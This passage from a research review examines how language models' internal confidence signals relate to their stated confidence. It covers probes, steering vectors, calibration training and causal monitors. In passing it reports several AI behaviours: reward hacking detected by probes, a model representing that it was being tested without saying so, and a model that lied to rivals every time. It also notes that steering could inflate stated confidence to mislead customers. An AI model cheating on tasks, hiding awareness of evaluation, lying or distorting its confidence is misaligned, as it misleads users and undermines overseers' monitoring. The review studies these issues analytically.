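This is weaker support for a readout failure than it seems. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the result amounts to finding no relation between the two probes' directions. We would also expect this if stated confidence didn't follow accuracy, because probes trained on unrelated quantities usually find unrelated directions. The result is therefore mostly another sign of the miscalibration, not an explanation for it. The erasure test is similarly limited because it measured what a probe could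 still read, not whether the model's own ratings changed.

The result also depends on how one computes a direction. With the rating-only prompt, the accuracy and confidence directions had a similarity of up to +0.26 when Miao and Ungar subtracted averages instead of training probes. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions close to the difference between averages usually steer better, so this modest overlap may matter more for behaviour than the perpendicular directions the probes found.

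When the prompt asked for both an answer and a rating, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations associated with high confidence pointed away from those associated with high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence on hard problems.

The name does not fit the experiment well. The prompt in Miao and Ungar's appendix asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, when the model had not yet written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore could not have changed the activations, though expecting to solve the problem may have. They also do not compare the calibration of the ratings under the two prompts.

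There is evidence that reasoning helps when it comes before the rating. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied DeepSeek R1-32B, which was regularly overconfident when it answered and then rated its confidence. Forcing it to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer greatly improved its ratings, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that the model uses the reasoning to explore the answers it might have given, much as researchers do when they sample many replies. Miao and Ungar's results therefore don't show that developers must keep reasoning and rating apart to get better ratings.

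### Steering the report towards a probe's estimate

To control stated confidence, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from eleven versions of the rating prompt. One told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they took the average activations for versions that produced ratings above 75% and subtracted the average activations for versions that produced ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions.

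Each subtraction uses the same question on both sides, so the vector cannot reflect how famous a subject is or how hard a problem is. This is an advantage over most confidence vectors in other studies. But the model's knowledge of the question is equally limited in every version, and only the instruction about how sure to sound changes. The vector therefore controls the confidence the model reports, but provides little evidence about any estimate behind that report.

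Steering controls the reported ratings very well. On maths problems, Llama's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% under the strongest negative steering in the main test and 86% under the strongest positive steering. A vector made from maths problems also changed ratings on trivia. The added vectors were up to 75% as long as a typical activation, far longer than in the Gemma 3 experiments.

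The remedy starts with a probe that reads the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt and predicts how likely the model is to succeed. The researchers then look up the steering strength that would make the average confidence rating match that prediction, and apply it while the model rates its confidence in a separate run. For example, Qwen's average rating on maths problems was 66% without steering, 36% at a strength of −0.5 and 29% at −0.75, so if the probe predicts 30% for a problem, the strength should be about −0.7.

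The calibration errors on maths problems, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Unsteered rating | Prompting method (SteerConf) | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Steering reduced the error by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper's summary gives a range of 4 to 7. The ratings are clearly better calibrated, but it is less clear that the model has become more honest.

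The number the model states comes from the probe, which Miao and Ungar trained on graded answers. If they replaced the probe's 30% with 80%, the same vector would make the model say 80%. Printing the probe's number next to the answer, without any steering, would help the reader about as much. The pipeline makes a report faithful only if the probe detects the model's own estimate, and they did not rule out that it detects the difficulty of the problem instead. They could test this by replacing the probe with a classifier given only the question's text, the control that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used.

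*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a related method that uses a probe to decide when to intervene on the model's attention heads. The aim is to lower unjustified confidence without also lowering justified confidence, as a uniform correction would. The method depends on the same assumption about what the probe measures.

### Training models to express uncertainty

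Training can change the model itself, so that it needs no probe or steering when it runs. A common approach penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2,$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. A model that is right 30% of the time pays an average of 0.57 if it always says 90%, and 0.21 if it always says 30%.

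This penalty falls as the model's ratings predict outcomes more accurately, and the model can reduce it without consulting any estimate of its own. Suppose the model answers 100 questions about minor novelists, with a 90% chance of being right on 25 of them and a 10% chance on the other 75. It gets 30 right on average. If it learns to say "30%" for every minor novelist, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish the novelists it knows from those it doesn't. If it has an internal signal that separates the two groups and learns to report it, the penalty falls further, from 0.21 to 0.09. The training therefore favours using an internal signal where one exists, but the 30% rule already achieves most of the improvement from 0.57 and may be easier to learn.

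Another problem is that reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring replies more likely, can reward only replies that the model produces. If a model nearly always gives 95% as its confidence, training will rarely reward an answer of 30%, even when 30% would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model on examples first, so that it starts with a more useful spread of confidence ratings.

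The metacognitive feedback method of Liu and colleagues is different because it rewards faithful calibration directly. They estimate a model's "intrinsic confidence" in each sentence from how well several of its sampled replies agree. The model also writes a confidence score for each sentence. A reply's faithfulness, $F$, is the share of its sentences for which the two numbers are close.

The model then has to predict $F$ for its own reply. The researchers measure how good this prediction is with

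$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F)^2,$$

and use it to adjust how strongly training reinforces the reply:

$$A = (o - \bar{o}) + (f - \bar{f})(1 + Z) \quad \text{if } f > \bar{f}.$$

Here $f$ is the reward for faithfulness, $o$ combines the rewards for accuracy, factual calibration and format, and the bars mark averages over the replies to the same prompt. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier. Suppose two replies are equally faithful, with $F = 0.75$. If the model predicted 0.95 for the first, $Z$ is 0.96 and the faithfulness term is multiplied by 1.96. If it predicted 0.05 for the second, $Z$ is 0.51 and the multiplier is 1.51.

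Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA, and the researchers tested the models on ten datasets, including mathematics. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1:

| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to make it more faithful. Most of Llama's gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, while all of Qwen's came from the added feedback. The results on mathematics suggest that the models learned more than just to hedge about obscure people.

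"Intrinsic confidence" in this study describes the model's behaviour, not its activations. It is a better target than correctness for this purpose, but a model could still learn to predict it from the difficulty of the question, as a probe for semantic entropy could. The score can also improve because training can change the target. If training makes the model's samples agree more, high stated confidence becomes faithful even if the model states the same confidence as before. Training did change Llama's answers, since its accuracy rose from 31% to 41%.

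For ordinary prose, Liu and colleagues add a step in which a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply with hedging phrases chosen to match the scores. People strongly preferred these hedges to those from an earlier training method. In the finished text, though, a word like "probably" is Gemini's choice, based on the original model's score.

### Do the words follow the signal?

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training helps a model express uncertainty it already represents. In the paper, training moved most wrong answers from high to low stated confidence without reducing accuracy. The changes appeared mainly in late layers, where activations became more clearly ordered from low to high confidence. However, a model that had learned new cues about topics might show a similar order, since its late layers would also have to sort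 answers by the confidence it was about to state.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests that the connection may not form easily. The paper reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its own sampled answers were. The preregistered version failed, and the training worked only after a change made once those results were known.

An intervention could test the connection more directly. Before training, researchers would find an internal confidence signal, for example in the activation just after the answer. They would copy that activation between two answers to the same question and measure how much the stated confidence changed, then repeat the swap after training. If training had made stated confidence depend more on the signal, the swap should have a larger effect. If calibration improved but the effect did not grow, the improvement must have come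 from something other than a stronger dependence on that signal.

They would need to compare log-odds, as in the PopQA abstention test. In percentage points, the same swap would seem to have a larger effect if training had only lowered ratings that were near the maximum. Training may also move the signal to a different layer or direction, so a weaker effect at the original location would not be conclusive.

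Researchers could also test whether a model's stated confidence follows its knowledge by changing what the model knows, which wouldn't require locating a signal. They could take a model that has finished its confidence training and teach it facts about 200 obscure novelists, with no confidence ratings in the material. The facts would include the year of the first book for half of the novelists and the birthplace for the other half, so that all the names became equally familiar. If the model's stated confidence follows its knowledge, it should become more confident about the year of the first book only for the novelists whose year it was taught. A model that had learned to hedge about obscure novelists would hedge about all 200, and one that reported familiarity would become more confident about all 200.

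Neither test would be reliable if developers had used the same probe as a reward during training. The model could then earn the reward by changing its activations, so the probe's agreement with the model's words would no longer be independent evidence.

### What causal evidence adds to a monitor

Someone who wants to catch a model's mistakes needs a score that is lower for wrong answers, even when users ask new kinds of questions, but may not care whether the model's report is honest. Probes for correctness often fail to provide such a score. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a monitor is more dependable when it relies on information that the model itself uses.

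In one of their five tasks, Huang and co-authors gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a price range and an item's price, and asked whether the item fell within the range. Earlier work had shown that a language model can solve this by checking the price against each limit and combining the results. They used patching to find the part of the activation that held an intermediate result, copying candidate parts from one question into another and keeping the part that changed the answer as expected under this algorithm.

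To judge a new answer, they copied that part from the new question into several questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the model had worked out the new answer in its usual way, the copied part should produce the same answer there. If it produced a different one, the model had probably reached its original answer another way, and that answer was more likely to be wrong.

The researchers then changed conditions that should not matter, for example by switching the currency, adding typos or translating names. This method was the best predictor of correctness in eight of ten such tests, and it raised the average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. However, it requires extra runs of the model for every answer and an existing understanding of how the model solves the task. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for which only a rough mechanism was known, the model's output probabilities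 predicted correctness slightly better than this method under familiar conditions.

A simpler comparison in the same study isolates the value of the causal information. The researchers trained ordinary correctness probes at the last token of the prompt, as is usual, and on the parts of the activation that held the causal variables. Under familiar conditions, the two kinds of probe scored the same on four of the five tasks. Across the ten tests under changed conditions, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the last-token probes and 0.78 for the causal-variable probes. All of the gain came from the price, name and factual-recall tasks, with none on MMLU or on a task about withholding information on Harry Potter.

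This finding doesn't apply directly to confidence signals. The variables in the study were steps towards the answer, such as whether a price exceeded the lower limit. If the model gets such a step wrong, its answer will usually be wrong too. A confidence signal helps cause the model's confidence rating or its decision to abstain, and it can be high even when the answer is a myth. Causal evidence about confidence should therefore make it easier to predict what a model will say or decline to answer under new conditions. Whether it also makes errors easier to predict is an open question. One reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues found some early-layer variables that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed them equally well whether its final answer was right or wrong.

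### When a correlational probe is enough

There is a good case for not requiring causal evidence in everyday monitoring. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team explains why it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to methods it can judge by their results on practical problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest tools, including probes, and adding complexity only when those fail.

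A company that uses a probe to find errors would gain little from knowing how the probe works. Suppose people review the 10% of answers that the probe rates lowest, and this catches half of all errors. The review still catches half if the probe works by detecting obscure names. The company can grade a random sample of answers every week and retrain the probe when its performance drops.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, found a clear signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. The monitor can raise an alarm as long as the signal accompanies the cheating, even if it doesn't cause it.

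The argument is weaker when nobody can grade the answers. A company may not discover for months that its model gave bad advice about a new drug, and by then the probe may have missed thousands of similar errors. It is also weaker when errors are rare but serious, because a weekly sample may contain none. In both cases, the company has to rely on evidence about how the probe works because it can't reliably check whether the probe is still working. A probe that only detects obscure names also treats some users badly even when it functions as intended, since it flags correct answers about unfamiliar subjects and misses mistakes about famous ones.

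Developers already use models' internal signals, though mostly to look for misconduct. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has turned from fully explaining networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text will miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

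*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a tool. One model turns an activation into a short description, and another is used to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

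A description like "unsure of the date" from such a tool would be easier to read than a probe's score, but it would raise the same doubts about fame and difficulty. To test the description, researchers could change "unsure" to "sure" and use the second model to rebuild the activation from the edited text. They could then put that activation back into the original model and see whether the stated confidence rises.

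### Awareness and truthfulness

Miao and Ungar write that a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong, and Goodfire's title uses the same word for cheating. The word is harmless as shorthand for information in the activations, but that information does not show that the model is aware of anything. A car uses an estimate of its remaining fuel to switch on a warning light, and we don't conclude from this that the car is aware of running low. Even if a confidence signal passed every test of sensitivity, specificity and causal use, it would not settle whether the model is aware.

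Steyvers and Peters warn that models may seem to assess themselves as people do without doing so. They also cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when interpreting an uncertain statement. A signal that mixes the two could still help predict errors, but it would be poor evidence of even modest self-awareness.

A working confidence signal doesn't make a model's answers true. If the signal is high for a myth, a model that faithfully reports its confidence will state the myth confidently. Similarly, Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that when a passage contains a wrong date, making a model rely more on the passage can make its answer more faithful to the source but less accurate.

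An accurate internal signal does not make a model honest, either. Jayabahu's Gemma model lied to rivals every time, even though a probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly. An unfaithful report is not necessarily a lie, since a model may habitually state 90% without aiming to mislead. But the tools for correcting such reports can also distort them. A company that can steer stated confidence towards a probe's estimate can just as easily steer it to 95% for every answer it wants customers to accept.
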